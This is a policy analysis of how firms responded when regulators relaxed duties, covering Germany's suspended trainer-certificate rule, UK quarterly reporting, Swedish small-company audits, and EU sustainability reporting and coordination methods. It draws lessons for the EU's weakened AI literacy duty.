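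Trainers no longer had to show the certificate, but they still had a binding duty to be competent to teach, and the chambers still had to make sure that they were. Courses and exams continued for anyone who wanted them, and some chamber advisers recommended the course to firms, so the exam had become an encouraged practice.

This arrangement left the chambers unsure what to do. Some routinely issued formal exemptions, and some issued them only on request. Others refused, reasoning that they could not exempt anyone from a rule that was not in force. Some, mainly in the crafts, kept demanding the certificate. How much a firm gained from the suspension therefore depended on its chamber.

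One sign-maker interviewed for the research experienced both approaches. He had neither the certificate nor any vocational qualification, but he had run his business for almost ten years. His chamber let him train on condition that he took the exam later, and he said this condition lapsed when the rule was suspended. When he hired a second apprentice, this time in a craft occupation, the crafts chamber told him to take the exam after all.

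### Few firms knew about the change

The researchers drew a random sample of 15,000 firms from the Federal Employment Agency's register, stratified by size and training history. They surveyed the firms by post, online and telephone between April and June 2007. They received 2,599 usable replies, a response rate of 24% after excluding firms that had closed or were otherwise ineligible, and weighted them to represent 1.45 million firms. Only 15% of firms with fewer than ten employees and no apprentices replied, so the results are least certain for many of the firms the government most wanted to attract. The researchers also surveyed 228 training advisers from 102 of the 135 chambers and visited ten firms that had started or resumed training after 2002.

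Four years into the suspension, 70% of firms knew of the rule on trainers, but only 20% knew that the government had suspended it. Awareness of the suspension was 15% among firms with fewer than ten employees and 68% among those with at least 250. *Mehr Ausbildungsbetriebe* (Ulmer and Jablonka 2007), an earlier report on the same surveys, put awareness at 35% in industry and 13% in the crafts, where many firms were unaffected because a master craftsman ran them.

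Even firms that knew of the suspension often misunderstood it. Only 56% of them realised that trainers still needed teaching skills. More than a third thought the downgrade went further than it did, with 21% believing that knowing the occupation was now enough and 17% believing that any firm could train.

An earlier survey came from the establishment panel of the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), which questions employers every year. In the summer of 2003, it asked firms entitled to train whether they met the requirements because of the suspension. Hartung reports the shares that said yes:

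| Firms entitled to train | Western Germany | Eastern Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 employees | 6.9% | 7.8% |
| 10–49 employees | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| 50–499 employees | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| 500 or more employees | 3.8% | Too few firms |
| Agriculture and forestry | Too few firms | Too few firms |
| Manufacturing | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Construction | 4.2% | 6.4% |
| Trade, transport and communications | 10.2% | 8.1% |
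| Private services | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| Non-profit and public bodies | 4.2% | Too few firms |
| All | 6.5% | 7.2% |

The smallest firms gained most, but only by a few percentage points, and trade gained more than construction or manufacturing. The survey began two months after the government's decision, and a firm entitled to train may never take on an apprentice. About 36% of the firms not entitled to train had heard of the suspension. Of those that had heard, 6% in the west and 7% in the east intended to seek permission as a result, or about 2% of all firms not entitled to train.

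### Fewer new training firms than the minister expected

To estimate how many firms made use of the suspension, Ulmer and Jablonka started with the roughly 170,000 that began or resumed training after 2002. Of these, 12%, or about 20,500 firms, said the suspension had made it easier to start. But more than half of those firms had a certified trainer and could probably have started anyway. Excluding them leaves about 8,500 firms, or 2,100 a year.

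A second group, about 20,000 firms, had trained before 2003 and said the suspension had enabled them to train more. Some may have started training in occupations for which they had no certified trainer. Together, the groups amount to 7,000 to 10,000 firms a year, between a third and a half of the number the minister had mentioned.

The minister's figure was for firms, not training places. To estimate places, the researchers multiplied the number of new training firms by the average number of apprentices each had hired, which was 3.3 over four years, or about two in firms where nobody had a certificate. They assumed one extra place for each established firm and arrived at a range of 10,000 to 25,000 places a year. The upper end is a little high, since the components add up to about 22,000.

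Even the lower estimates may be too high, because they rest on firms' own opinions. A firm that answered "easier" might have offered training anyway. The researchers visited ten firms, seven of which had put people without a certificate in charge of training, and concluded that the AEVO would probably not have stopped any of the ten from training. Most would have paid for the exam if their chamber had insisted, and some would probably have obtained an exemption.

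The estimates may also be too low, because the questionnaire asked about the suspension's effects only if a firm had heard of it. A chamber could have approved an uncertified trainer without the owner learning that the law had changed. About 61,000 of the new training firms reported no certified trainer, and only 8,500 of them credited the suspension. The other 52,500 presumably included firms with exemptions, as well as medical practices and law firms, to which the rule had never applied, but some may have benefited without knowing it.

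Most of the beneficiaries were small firms, as the government had intended. Of the new training firms that credited the suspension, 67% had fewer than ten employees and 28% had between ten and 19. But firms with fewer than ten employees made up 74% of all new training firms, so the suspension does not seem to have attracted them in particular. Services accounted for 38% of the beneficiaries and trade for 28%.

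The certificate was probably not the main obstacle to training for most firms. Only 16% said that dropping the certificate requirement was a very important public measure for promoting training, compared with 34% for financial help with qualifying trainers and 69% for better preparation in schools.

### Why many firms still had qualified trainers

In 2007, 71% of firms that had trained apprentices before 2003 said they had staff with the AEVO qualification, as did 64% of firms that had started training since then and 39% of firms with no apprentices. Having qualified staff was still common four years after Germany stopped requiring proof of the qualification. The survey has no comparable figure from before the suspension, so it cannot show how many firms stopped having qualified staff.

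Much of this persistence cost firms nothing. Nearly a million people passed the trainer exam between 1986 and 2006, and a certificate does not expire when the law changes. Of the firms that knew about the suspension, 39% said it did not concern them because they met the requirements anyway, and 28% said they still valued the qualification. Firms could give several answers, so these groups overlap. The second answer is better evidence that firms would continue voluntarily, because it implies they would be willing to pay for the next trainer's course.

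The number of people taking the exam shows more directly whether firms went on investing. Ulmer and Jablonka report that a considerable number still passed each year, but fewer than before 2003. Other figures give only a rough picture:

| Period | People who passed the trainer exam |
|---|---|
| 1986–2006 | Nearly 1 million, or just under 48,000 a year on average |
| Apparently 2009, when the rule returned | 27,929 |
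| 2020 | 76,446 |

The figure of 27,929 comes from the BIBB, which also reports that 83,025 people took the exam in 2020, 15,453 fewer than in the year before the pandemic (BIBB, 2022). If the three counts cover the same kinds of exam, passes fell by about two fifths from their long-run average and then almost tripled. The counts may not be comparable, since some could include the teaching part of the master's exam. But if firms were relying on qualifications acquired under the old rule, one would expect new certificates to fall while most firms still had a certified trainer. A longer suspension would have shown whether firms replaced trainers who retired.

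### Dropouts and exam results

The evaluation also compared firms with and without certified trainers. The two groups gave almost the same answers to seven general statements, including ones about checking apprentices' training records and trying to improve training. Their answers differed more on questions about the trainers themselves or the apprentices' success.

| Firm's own report | Firms with certified trainers | New training firms that credited the suspension and had no certified trainer |
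|---|---|---|
| Staff who instruct apprentices were very well prepared | 76% | 53% |
| Some staff specialise in planning training | 31% | 18% |
| Apprentices very rarely have difficulty in exams | 68% | 54% |
| Apprentices always get good final grades | 57% | 40% |
| Apprentices who dropped out | 13% | 29% |

The average dropout rate was 15% across all firms and 21% across firms without certified trainers, new and old. The exam results are managers' impressions, not grades from the chambers' records. By 2007, only apprentices who had started in the first two years of the suspension had finished, so a new training firm might have based its answer on one graduate or none.

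The advisers were less alarmed than one might expect from these figures. Of those surveyed, 80% saw a greater need for advice in firms without certified trainers than in other firms, and 37% saw more conflicts between trainers and apprentices. But only 28% saw more dropouts, and only 16% saw worse exam results. Because the chambers organise apprentices' final exams, the last figure is a useful check on what managers said.

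The advisers split almost evenly on whether the suspension had lowered the quality of vocational training, with 49% saying it had and 47% disagreeing. The crafts chambers were much more critical than the chambers of industry and commerce, at 68% against 32%. The crafts chambers may have seen worse cases, because a reform of craft law had allowed more people to open a business without a master's certificate. They may also have been defending a qualification central to their tradition.

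### How much of the gap the certificate explains

Firms without certified trainers differed from the others in many ways, so self-selection could have produced much of the gap. Many had never trained anyone before. They were often small, with a narrow range of work, and may have had to accept apprentices whom larger firms had turned down. Ulmer and Jablonka acknowledge this. When they allowed for firm size and industry, the gap shrank but did not disappear. They had no data on the apprentices' school grades or motivation.

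A rough calculation from their figures removes part of the problem by comparing only firms that were new to training and credited the suspension. These firms hired about 67,000 apprentices, of whom 21% dropped out. About 17,000 of the apprentices were in firms without a certified trainer, where the dropout rate was 29%, which implies a rate of about 18% among the other 50,000. The gap between new training firms with and without a certified trainer is therefore about 11 percentage points, smaller than the 16 in the table but still substantial. Firm size could explain some of this gap, since the firms with certified trainers had hired about four apprentices each and the others about two.

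The 29% figure also comes from a small group. If 5% of the 1,475 new training firms in the sample belonged to this group, it contained about 74 firms and 150 apprentices, and chance alone could have moved the rate by about seven percentage points in either direction. The questionnaire also counted apprentices hired since 2003 but dropouts only since 2004. An established firm's dropouts could include apprentices hired before the suspension, which would make the gap look smaller than it was.

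At half of the ten case-study firms, an apprentice had dropped out or failed the final exam, and the researchers found no link with the trainer's formal qualification. One consultancy's apprentice left because she had wanted to work in publishing. The sign-maker's first apprentice failed because the practical exam required him to dress a shop window, which the firm never did. A teaching course might have helped the owner notice that gap in the training, but the chamber could also have found it by comparing the firm's work with the exam syllabus.

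Ten firms are too few to rule out an effect, but the visits also revealed a weakness in the rule. At a shipping company, a member of management had the certificate, but the employee who was to train the apprentice did not. Under the AEVO, the company could have complied by naming the manager as the responsible trainer while the employee did the teaching. After the suspension, it named the employee.

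The comparison does not show whether the suspension made any existing training firm worse. Ulmer and Gutschow later described a rise in dropouts at firms without certified trainers, but the evaluation compared different firms at one time and did not follow the same firms from before 2003. The entry of inexperienced firms would lower average quality even if every established firm trained as well as before. Some apprentices in poor training places might otherwise have had no place at all. Even at a dropout rate of 29%, about 12,000 of the 17,000 apprentices in the new firms without certified trainers had not dropped out by the time of the survey.

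The suspension did not affect all employers, so a stronger test was possible. The AEVO had never covered the free professions, and trades that required a master's certificate continued to meet its standard. If dropouts had risen after 2003 in the affected occupations but not in these others, the suspension would have been a more likely cause.

### The rule returns, with an exemption

The AEVO came back into force on 1 August 2009 with the support of employers and unions. Ulmer and Gutschow describe the decision as a response to the evaluation. Their later account, *Die novellierte Ausbilder-Eignungsverordnung (AEVO) von 2009* (2013), adds that the shortage of training places had eased, which allowed attention to return to quality. The government had suspended the proof of qualification when places were scarce, and it had less reason to continue the suspension once fewer young people were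 applying.

Most firms surveyed and most chamber advisers had also favoured a rule. In the 2007 survey, 59% of firms considered a legal requirement necessary to secure a minimum qualification for trainers, although 53% thought many firms could not afford the cost and 44% called it a bureaucratic hurdle. Among the chamber advisers, 77% wanted the AEVO back, most of them in revised form, and 3% wanted to abolish it.

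The new version kept a written and a practical exam but was more specific about what trainers should be able to do. They now had to plan training around the firm's work and recognise conflicts with apprentices before these led to dropouts. The revision therefore addressed one of the problems the advisers had reported.

When the rule returned in 2009, trainers who had worked during the suspension without any complaint from their chamber still did not have to show an exam certificate, under section 7. This spared experienced people a beginner's exam, but it also let part of the suspension's effect continue after the rule returned. A trainer who started at 30 in 2008 could go on training apprentices for decades without a certificate. In industry and commerce, the number of exemptions rose from 20,128 in 2008 to 36,239 in 2009. According to the BIBB, the chambers' national association linked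 this increase to the suspension. Trainers may have wanted written proof of their exemption before the rule returned.

### How far the case carries over to AI

The German rule resembles a competence duty for AI users. Both make a firm responsible for what its staff can do, and small firms have the most difficulty bearing the cost. Under either, the person with the qualification may not be the one doing the work, as at the shipping company. A firm could send its head of compliance on an AI course without training the clerk who relies on the system every day.

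Germany, however, still required trainers to be competent and only stopped requiring proof, whereas the EU's 2026 change to the AI literacy duty kept the obligation to act but removed the level of competence that firms had to aim for. Dropping the German proof was also meant to open up training places. Weakening the AI literacy duty mainly saves money, because the duty never required firms to get permission before using AI.

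German firms could also draw on an exam that had existed for three decades and on the many people who had passed it. AI literacy has no comparable exam, and the original duty was less than 18 months old when legislators weakened it. Firms that trained staff only because of the duty have had less time to make training a habit, and would have fewer qualified people to draw on if they stopped.

The chambers continued to assess new training firms during the suspension, sometimes with a visit and sometimes only on paper. A firm that buys an AI system to sort job applications faces no similar check on whether its recruiters understand the system. The chambers also have a record of apprentices who leave or fail their exams, whereas a recruiter who wrongly accepts an AI system's rejection of a good applicant may never find out. To repeat the German evaluation for AI users, researchers would first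 have to test staff on cases where the right answer is known.

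## Reporting and audit duties that were lifted: what companies stopped doing

The effects of downgrading a reporting or audit duty are easier to study than those of downgrading a staff training duty, because anyone can check whether a company published a report and whether an auditor signed it. In 2014, the United Kingdom stopped requiring listed companies to report between their half-year results, and about nine in ten continued to do so at first. Sweden stopped requiring small companies to have audits in 2010, and five years later most of them did not have one. The difference is probably due partly to who wanted the information and partly to how many of the companies were new. The European Union narrowed its sustainability reporting duty in 2026, and the first reports under the new limits are not due until 2028.

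### Britain's light reporting duty, 2007 to 2014

Before 2007, listed companies in the UK had to publish results twice a year. Regulators encouraged them to issue trading statements in between, and some chose to report every quarter. An EU directive then required two more reports a year. In each, a company had to explain the main events of the period and describe its financial position in general terms, but it did not have to include a balance sheet or income statement.

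Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal (2017), in *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies*, counted 224 companies that already reported quarterly by choice and 515 that started because they were required to. About 30% of these companies, then, reported quarterly while it was voluntary.

The duty produced many more reports, but fewer that contained the main figures. A longer version of the research, by Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2019), in *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting*, gives the counts for companies outside the financial sector:

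| Companies | 2005, before the duty | 2010, under the duty |
|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 504 | 669 |
| Published any quarterly report | 155 | 669 |
| Gave both sales and earnings | 82 | 55 |

Among companies that had reported voluntarily, the share giving both figures fell from 52% to 19%. Nallareddy and colleagues suggest that these companies took the regulator's acceptance of descriptive reports as a sign that they could do less. The decline had begun before 2007, and the financial crisis soon followed, so the duty may not explain all of it. The share forecasting their annual sales or earnings also rose from 28% to 50%, which gave investors some information in another form. Even so, a modest duty can bring reluctant firms up to a minimum while giving others an excuse to fall back to it. The EU's current AI literacy duty, which sets no level that staff must reach, could have the same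 effect on firms that already train staff thoroughly.

The reports varied widely in content and length. The researchers read the reports of 100 randomly chosen companies for 2010 and found that 10% contained both an income statement and a balance sheet. Another 47% gave neither sales nor earnings but included other numbers, such as industry measures, and 36% contained only description. The reports averaged five pages and ranged from one to 40.

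### Who stopped after 2014

The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator, lifted the duty on 7 November 2014. A government-commissioned review by the economist John Kay had recommended this in 2012, and the EU had removed its own requirement in 2013. The main aim was to relieve pressure on managers to think only about the next few months. Companies still had to disclose price-sensitive news promptly. They also remained liable to investors for statements in their voluntary reports that managers knew were untrue, so a company that kept reporting took a legal risk it could have avoided by stopping.

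Of the 471 companies studied, 45 (just under 10%) stopped. The 2017 version dates this count to the end of 2015, and the 2019 version to October 2016. On either date, about 90% of companies were still doing voluntarily what only about 30% had done before the duty. The duty lasted less than eight years but seems to have made a minority practice normal. Some companies might have started anyway as more foreign investors bought their shares, but such a large difference is hard to explain without the duty.

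The companies that stopped quarterly reporting were relatively small, and most had not published forecasts while it was compulsory. In a statistical model, a company that gave forecasts had about 60% lower odds of stopping than a similar company that did not. Once the model included forecasting, the effect of size was too weak to distinguish from chance. A company's willingness to talk to investors may therefore matter more than its size, although the two often go together. Energy companies were also more likely to stop. Oil prices had fallen and many of these companies were losing money, so they may have been glad to announce bad news less often.

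Pozen and colleagues also note that only nine of the 45 companies that stopped had reported quarterly before 2007, and infer that the companies that continued were more open by disposition. But most companies in the sample started reporting quarterly only under the duty, which weakens that inference. If the 471 companies had the same mix as the 2010 sample, about 122 had reported quarterly before 2007 and 349 had not. About 93% of the first group and 90% of the second would then have continued after the duty was lifted.

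The practitioners interviewed gave several reasons for continuing to report. Companies already had the staff and routines to produce the reports, so the extra cost was small. Investors were used to the reports and might take it as a sign of trouble if they stopped. Managers also liked to choose when and how they presented their performance. Without a scheduled report, they would have to make more announcements in response to events, and analysts would draw conclusions from American competitors that did report quarterly.

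### What changed at the companies that stopped

The end of quarterly reporting did not lead companies to invest more. Nallareddy and colleagues compared the companies that stopped with those that continued, before and after the change, and found no significant difference in spending on equipment, buildings or research. That comparison covers one year and 45 companies, so it could easily have missed a small effect. The duty's introduction in 2007 is a better test because it affected hundreds of companies, and it did not reduce their investment either. Pozen and colleagues observe that a manager who stops worrying about the next three months may worry about the next six instead, although a worthwhile investment can take three to five years to pay off.

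The companies that stopped lost analysts, who study companies and advise investors whether to buy their shares. Coverage fell at other companies too, but by less. The remaining analysts forecast earnings about as accurately as before, presumably because they found the information elsewhere. For a small company, fewer analysts can mean fewer buyers for its shares. Companies that stopped therefore faced a modest market penalty, unlike under the German trainer rule, where an apprentice's parents were unlikely to know whether the trainer had a certificate.

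### Investors ask companies to stop

In late 2016 the Investment Association, which represents the firms that manage much of Britain's savings, called on companies to end quarterly reporting. Its members saw the reports "as a distraction", according to IAS Plus' *Investment Association calls on companies to cease quarterly reporting* (2016). Legal & General, one of the country's largest investors, had also written to the boards of the 350 largest listed companies supporting the end of the requirement, according to IBTimes UK's *Legal and General support removal of quarterly reporting for FTSE listed companies*.

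By September 2017, 43 companies in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest listed companies, and 167 in the FTSE 250, the next tier, did not report quarterly, according to the Investment Association's *Quarterly reporting falls as companies focus on the long-term* (2017). Norton Rose Fulbright's *Essential corporate news* (2017) reports that 70 FTSE 100 companies had done so in October 2016, so the number fell by 13 in eleven months. The association credited its own campaign. It had no comparison group, and some companies might have stopped anyway, but the timing is consistent with its claim. Companies that had continued partly to please investors had less reason to do so once prominent investors told them it was unnecessary.

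These figures seem to conflict with the earlier finding that only 10% had stopped. The association counted 30 of the largest 100 companies as already not reporting quarterly in October 2016. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. The academic researchers left out financial companies, while the FTSE 250 includes many investment funds, whose trade body had welcomed the end of the duty. The researchers also counted any quarterly statement, however short, whereas the association may have counted only fuller reports.

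A recent count separates full reports from short updates. Lux, Tuero and Pelaez (2026), in *The Proposed Shift Toward Semi-Annual Reporting in the United States*, examined 75 UK companies, the 25 largest in each of three bands of market value:

| Market value | Full quarterly report | Short quarterly update | Half-yearly only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $10 billion | 64% | 28% | 8% |
| $2–10 billion | 4% | 72% | 24% |
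| Below $2 billion | 4% | 52% | 44% |
| All 75 companies | 24% | 51% | 25% |

Lux and colleagues conclude that companies drift towards the legal minimum and that smaller ones have moved "overwhelmingly" to half-yearly reporting, but their figures support a milder conclusion. More than half of the smallest companies still published something every quarter. The old duty required only a short update, so three quarters of the 75 companies were still doing roughly what the law had required. The researchers treat the short updates as replacements for comprehensive reports, but few British companies had published comprehensive reports even under the duty.

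The share of companies reporting only twice a year may have risen from 10% soon after the change to 25% in 2026. If companies had at first kept reporting more often out of habit, we would expect a slow decline like this in more frequent reporting. However, the two figures come from different samples, and neither shows whether the increase came from established companies that cut back or from newly listed ones that never reported more often.

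### The American proposal

The United States is now considering a similar change. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates its stock markets, has required quarterly reports since 1970. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting*, proposed in May 2026, would let companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones, alongside their annual report. Public comments were due by 6 July. MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* cites a count by the accounting professor Tzachi Zach, who found that 99.5% of more than 170,000 original letters opposed the plan. People who write to a regulator are not a cross-section of investors, but opposition on that scale suggests that many shareholders would notice if a company stopped reporting quarterly.

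The plan was still a proposal in late November. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reports that four accounting professors think the SEC has overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

In *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), Lux and colleagues predict that many companies that choose half-yearly reporting would still release important figures every quarter, at least initially. Quarterly releases would help them raise capital and let them buy back shares, which is legally risky while a company holds unpublished news. Loan agreements may also require quarterly figures whatever the SEC decides, they add.

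Britain's 10% is nevertheless a poor forecast for America, where companies would have more to gain from stopping their quarterly filings or replacing them with press releases. A British company that stopped no longer had to write a few pages of description, while an American quarterly filing contains full financial statements and takes far more work. The releases that continued in Britain were short and hard to compare, and a similar shift in America would lose more information because the compulsory reports contain more.

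The researchers disagree about whether to relax quarterly reporting only for small companies. Lux and colleagues favour keeping quarterly reports for large companies and letting smaller ones report twice a year in a standard format, because the cost burdens smaller companies most. Pozen and colleagues would rather give companies of every size a simpler quarterly report. They fear that a separate rule for small companies would make their shares harder to trade and their capital more expensive. The British companies that stopped quarterly reporting lost analyst coverage, which gives that fear some support.

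### Small companies without an audit

In an audit, an independent accountant checks a company's annual accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are reliable. Britain began exempting small companies from mandatory audits in 1994, starting with those whose turnover was £90,000 or less. It raised the limit to £1 million in 2000 and £5.6 million in 2004, each time letting more companies choose whether to be audited.

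Lennox and Pittman, in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, used the 2004 change to study what lenders can learn from that choice. A company that pays for a voluntary audit shows that it is willing to let an outsider examine its books, which lenders can't infer from an audit that every company must have. To isolate this signal, they focused on companies that had an audit both before and after the change. The checking stayed the same for these companies, so any change in how lenders saw them should have come from their choice to be audited.

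One study found that companies that kept the audit once it became voluntary tended to receive better credit ratings, while those that dropped it tended to receive worse ones. The study covered 5,139 small private companies, according to *Voluntary vs mandatory audits*, Lennox's ISCA article explaining the reasoning to accountants.

Suppose a bank lends to 100 small companies. Half are careful and have a 2% chance of defaulting, and half are careless and have a 6% chance. If all of them must have an audit, the bank cannot tell them apart and assumes a 4% risk for each. Now suppose the audit becomes voluntary, and 40 of the careful companies keep it but only 10 of the careless ones do. The average risk is then 2.8% among companies with an audit and 5.2% among those without. The bank can offer the first group cheaper loans, even though no company has become safer.

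A downgrade can therefore make a practice more valuable to the firms that keep it. In the decision model, the value of outside approval rises for these firms because their choice now sets them apart. It rises only if outsiders can see the choice and care about it. An audit report meets both conditions, since it appears with the accounts and lenders read it. A firm's AI training is much harder to see from outside, and a customer would learn little from a certificate that any firm can get by running a short online course.

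When the British turnover limit was £10.2 million, the credit agency Graydon warned that companies dropping their audit could find it harder to get credit from banks and suppliers, according to Accountancy Age's *Unaudited accounts risk credit rating and wider economy* (2016). Graydon sells credit assessments, so it has an interest in reliable accounts, but its warning is consistent with what Lennox and Pittman found.

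Signalling does not settle whether audits should be compulsory. Dedman, Kausar and Lennox note in *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms* that an audit has some features of a public good, because people who do not pay for it also benefit. A supplier can rely on a customer's audited accounts, and a tax inspector can spend less time on them. The company has little reason to count those benefits when deciding whether to pay for an audit, so companies left to themselves may buy too few.

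### What Sweden lost when auditors left

Sweden made audits voluntary for small limited companies in 2010. The size limits were low by European standards, so the exemption covered only very small businesses. Most of the companies that could go without an auditor did so, but about 40% still hired one, according to Benjaminson and Vesterinen (2015), who put the average cost at 15,000 kronor a year.

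Only about 20% of newly founded small companies exempt from the audit duty had an auditor, half the share among all exempt companies. The two figures come from separate accounts of the reform and may not cover quite the same companies, but the gap is wide.

The Swedish National Audit Office's *Abolition of audit obligation for small limited companies* (2017) concludes that the reform had few positive effects, increased the risk of tax evasion and made economic crime harder to fight. The office recommended bringing the duty back. Its verdict is based on benefits of auditing that a company doesn't consider when deciding for itself. When a company drops its audit, the owner saves the auditor's fee, but the tax authority has to find errors that an auditor might have caught.

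The resulting harm is harder to measure. Reports of economic crime increased after the reform, but so did the number of companies. The Swedish Tax Agency and auditors saw a clear link between economic crime and the end of compulsory audits, while accounting consultants saw none. Auditors had lost business through the reform and consultants could hope to gain some, so both had a financial interest in the answer. The Tax Agency expanded its checks and found a larger share of errors among newly founded companies, perhaps because their owners didn't know the rules, and more errors in trades that handle a lot of cash. But inexperienced owners would probably make more mistakes even with an auditor, so a fair test would compare the error rate of companies founded shortly before 2010 with that of similar companies founded shortly after.

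### The EU's narrower sustainability duty

The European Union's downgrade is much more recent. A 2022 directive required companies to report on their effects on people and the environment, and on how social and environmental problems might affect their business. It was to apply in stages. The first group, mainly listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees, was due to report in 2025. That April, the EU postponed the start for the next groups by two years, before any of them had to report.

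In February 2026 the EU narrowed the reporting duty. For financial years starting in 2027 or later, only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than 450 million euros in annual turnover have to report. Member states may also exempt companies in the first group that fall below these limits from reporting on 2025 and 2026.

Companies released from the duty can use a voluntary standard that the Commission designed for smaller firms and recommended in July 2025. A large company that needs data from its suppliers for its own report cannot require those with 1,000 employees or fewer to provide more than the standard contains. In the British and Swedish cases, investors and lenders could still ask for whatever they wanted. The EU has weakened both the duty and one source of outside pressure that might have replaced it.

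Most of the companies released had never had to publish a report under the directive, so they had no established practice to abandon. Some had spent money preparing, but they did not yet have readers who would notice a missing report. The smaller companies in the first group are a better comparison with Britain's listed companies, because they had already reported at least once.

These companies' stated plans are weak evidence, since telling a survey that it intends to report voluntarily doesn't commit a company to doing it. Researchers will need to count the reports that companies publish and separate full reports from those that use the shorter voluntary standard. Treating every document called a sustainability report as equivalent would repeat the problem with Britain's quarterly statements, where the number of reports didn't show how little many of them contained.

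### Why new companies never start

An established company may keep reporting out of habit, because it has already paid the set-up costs, and because readers expect the report and may suspect bad news if it stops. A new company that has never published a report faces no such expectation. Lifting the duty may therefore have little visible effect on companies that were subject to it and a large effect on those founded later.

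A practice can become much less common without any company giving it up, because new companies may be less likely to adopt it. For example, if 60% of the companies that exist when a duty is downgraded keep an audit for as long as they survive, but only 20% of new companies ever buy one, the share of companies with an audit will fall as new companies replace old ones.

| Share of companies founded after the downgrade | Share of all companies with an audit |
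|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 30% |
| All | 20% |

Sweden's 40% would fit the middle row, although the 60% is only an assumption. A study that followed the original companies would show no change from year to year, even as audits became steadily rarer across the economy. The British study of quarterly reporting has this limitation because it covered which existing reporters had stopped, not what newly listed companies did.

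The evidence for a gap between new and established firms is strongest in Sweden, but even there age is not the only possible explanation. New companies are usually smaller and may have no bank loan, so fewer people ask to see their accounts. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare old and new companies of the same size and with similar debts. If the gap disappeared, lenders' demands would explain it better than habit. The gap was much smaller during Germany's suspension of the trainer rule, perhaps because a new firm could hire someone who already held the certificate, whereas a company has to buy a new audit every year.

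For staff training on AI, the number of firms new to AI matters as much as the number of new firms. A firm that buys its first AI system after lawmakers weaken a training duty has no existing course or trainer to keep, however old the firm is. Most EU firms had probably not yet started using AI when legislators weakened the literacy duty.

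## The open method of coordination: common targets without sanctions

The AI Board's task of recommending common objectives for AI literacy resembles a method that the EU has used since the 1990s in fields where governments would not accept binding rules. Under this open method of coordination, governments set common targets, report on their progress and review one another, with no penalty for falling short. The method seems to have changed how governments discuss and organise employment and social policy, but the evidence that it changes what they do is much weaker. Any effect on firms is indirect, because the method addresses governments.

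### From the employment strategy of 1997 to a yearly review

The model for the method was the European Employment Strategy. *Tracing the Social OMC from its origins to Europe 2020* (Barcevičius, Weishaupt and Zeitlin, 2014) reports that governments preparing for a single currency feared mass unemployment would damage its credibility. The 1997 Amsterdam Treaty gave them a legal basis for common employment guidelines and a permanent committee of officials, and required each country to report every year in a national action plan. Governments launched the strategy in Luxembourg that November.

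In March 2000, heads of government met in Lisbon, named the procedure and extended it to fields such as social inclusion, research and enterprise policy. The European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* (2000) define it in four steps:

1. Governments agree on guidelines for the whole EU, with a timetable for reaching the goals.
2. Where appropriate, they choose indicators and benchmarks for comparing countries.
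3. Each country translates the guidelines into its own targets and measures.
4. Governments monitor and evaluate the results and review one another's policies.

The cycle then starts again. Under the employment strategy, the Council could also send a country non-binding recommendations.

Social inclusion was one of the first new fields. Governments adopted common objectives in December 2000 and began submitting two-year national plans the following summer. In December 2001 the Commission and the Council adopted a joint report on the plans. Experts led by the economist Anthony Atkinson drew up 18 indicators, but governments agreed on how to measure success only after writing their first plans.

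Since 2011, much of this coordination has taken place within the European Semester, the EU's yearly review of national economic policies. The Commission analyses each country's economy, the Council adopts recommendations for that country, and the Commission assesses progress a year later. The process is still running. The EESC's *2026 European Semester Spring Package* (2026) lists a proposal to update the employment guidelines, and the Council of the European Union (2026) reports that the employment and social protection committees examined progress on the 2025 recommendations.

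Only part of the Semester is coordination without sanctions. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The European Semester*, the Commission has sanctioning powers under the EU's rules on public finances and economic imbalances, but not over the other recommendations, including most of those on skills.

### Why a government might follow a target it can ignore

The most optimistic explanation is that officials learn from how other countries handle the same problem and copy what works. Peer pressure may also matter, because ministers do not want to explain a poor score to colleagues from other countries. Repeated discussion can also change the vocabulary of policy. A ministry that once thought of unemployment mainly in terms of benefits may start to plan for "employability", a word used in the Lisbon conclusions.

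Büchs (2008), in *The Open Method of Coordination as a ‘two-level game’*, emphasises that domestic groups may also use the method to pursue their own aims. Governments and non-governmental groups try to shape the European objectives, then use them selectively at home. A trade union that wants a right to training can quote an objective its government has signed, and a government can quote the same objective to defend an unpopular reform it already wanted. Büchs therefore considers it a mistake to ask how far the method "influences" a country, because the question assumes that pressure comes only from outside.

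Peer pressure can hinder learning. Governments learn most from each other when they admit what went wrong, but a government that expects to be ranked has reason to present its policies as successes. SIEPS's *Recalibrating the Open Method of Coordination* (2010), a literature review from a Swedish research institute, finds that targets and monitoring from above hindered learning. More indicators and stricter reviews may therefore increase peer pressure but reduce learning.

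A government that is persuaded still has to influence firms, which it can do through law, public funding or the social partners (the EU's term for employers' associations and trade unions). A national law can lead firms to expect a sanction if they do not adopt the practice, public funding can lower its cost, and a collective agreement can make it a condition of employment. A European target without sanctions can therefore become a binding duty on firms, but only if a national parliament chooses to impose one.

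### Changed ideas and procedures

The best-known defence of the method comes from Heidenreich and Zeitlin, who edited a collection of research on national employment and welfare reforms. They conclude that the method contributed significantly to substantive and procedural reforms, despite many institutional barriers. Substantive reforms change a policy itself, while procedural reforms change how a government makes it, for example by requiring ministries to coordinate with one another or consult charities. The collection includes a comparison of unemployment protection reforms in Belgium, Finland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and a study of whether the method was window dressing, a one-way influence or a reciprocal one in Belgium and France.

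Case studies suit this question because they can trace an idea from a European meeting into a national plan, but they are less able to show that a reform would not have happened otherwise. A government that already intended to change unemployment benefits may cite a European guideline in the plan it sends to Brussels, and the officials who wrote the plan may sincerely remember the guideline as important.

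In *Socializing the European Semester*, Zeitlin and Vanhercke (2014) argue that social policy gradually, though only partially, gained ground in the Semester after 2011. This matters to the method's defenders, who had reason to fear that economic policy would crowd out social policy. But it is an effect on the EU's own procedures and does not show that any national government followed the resulting advice.

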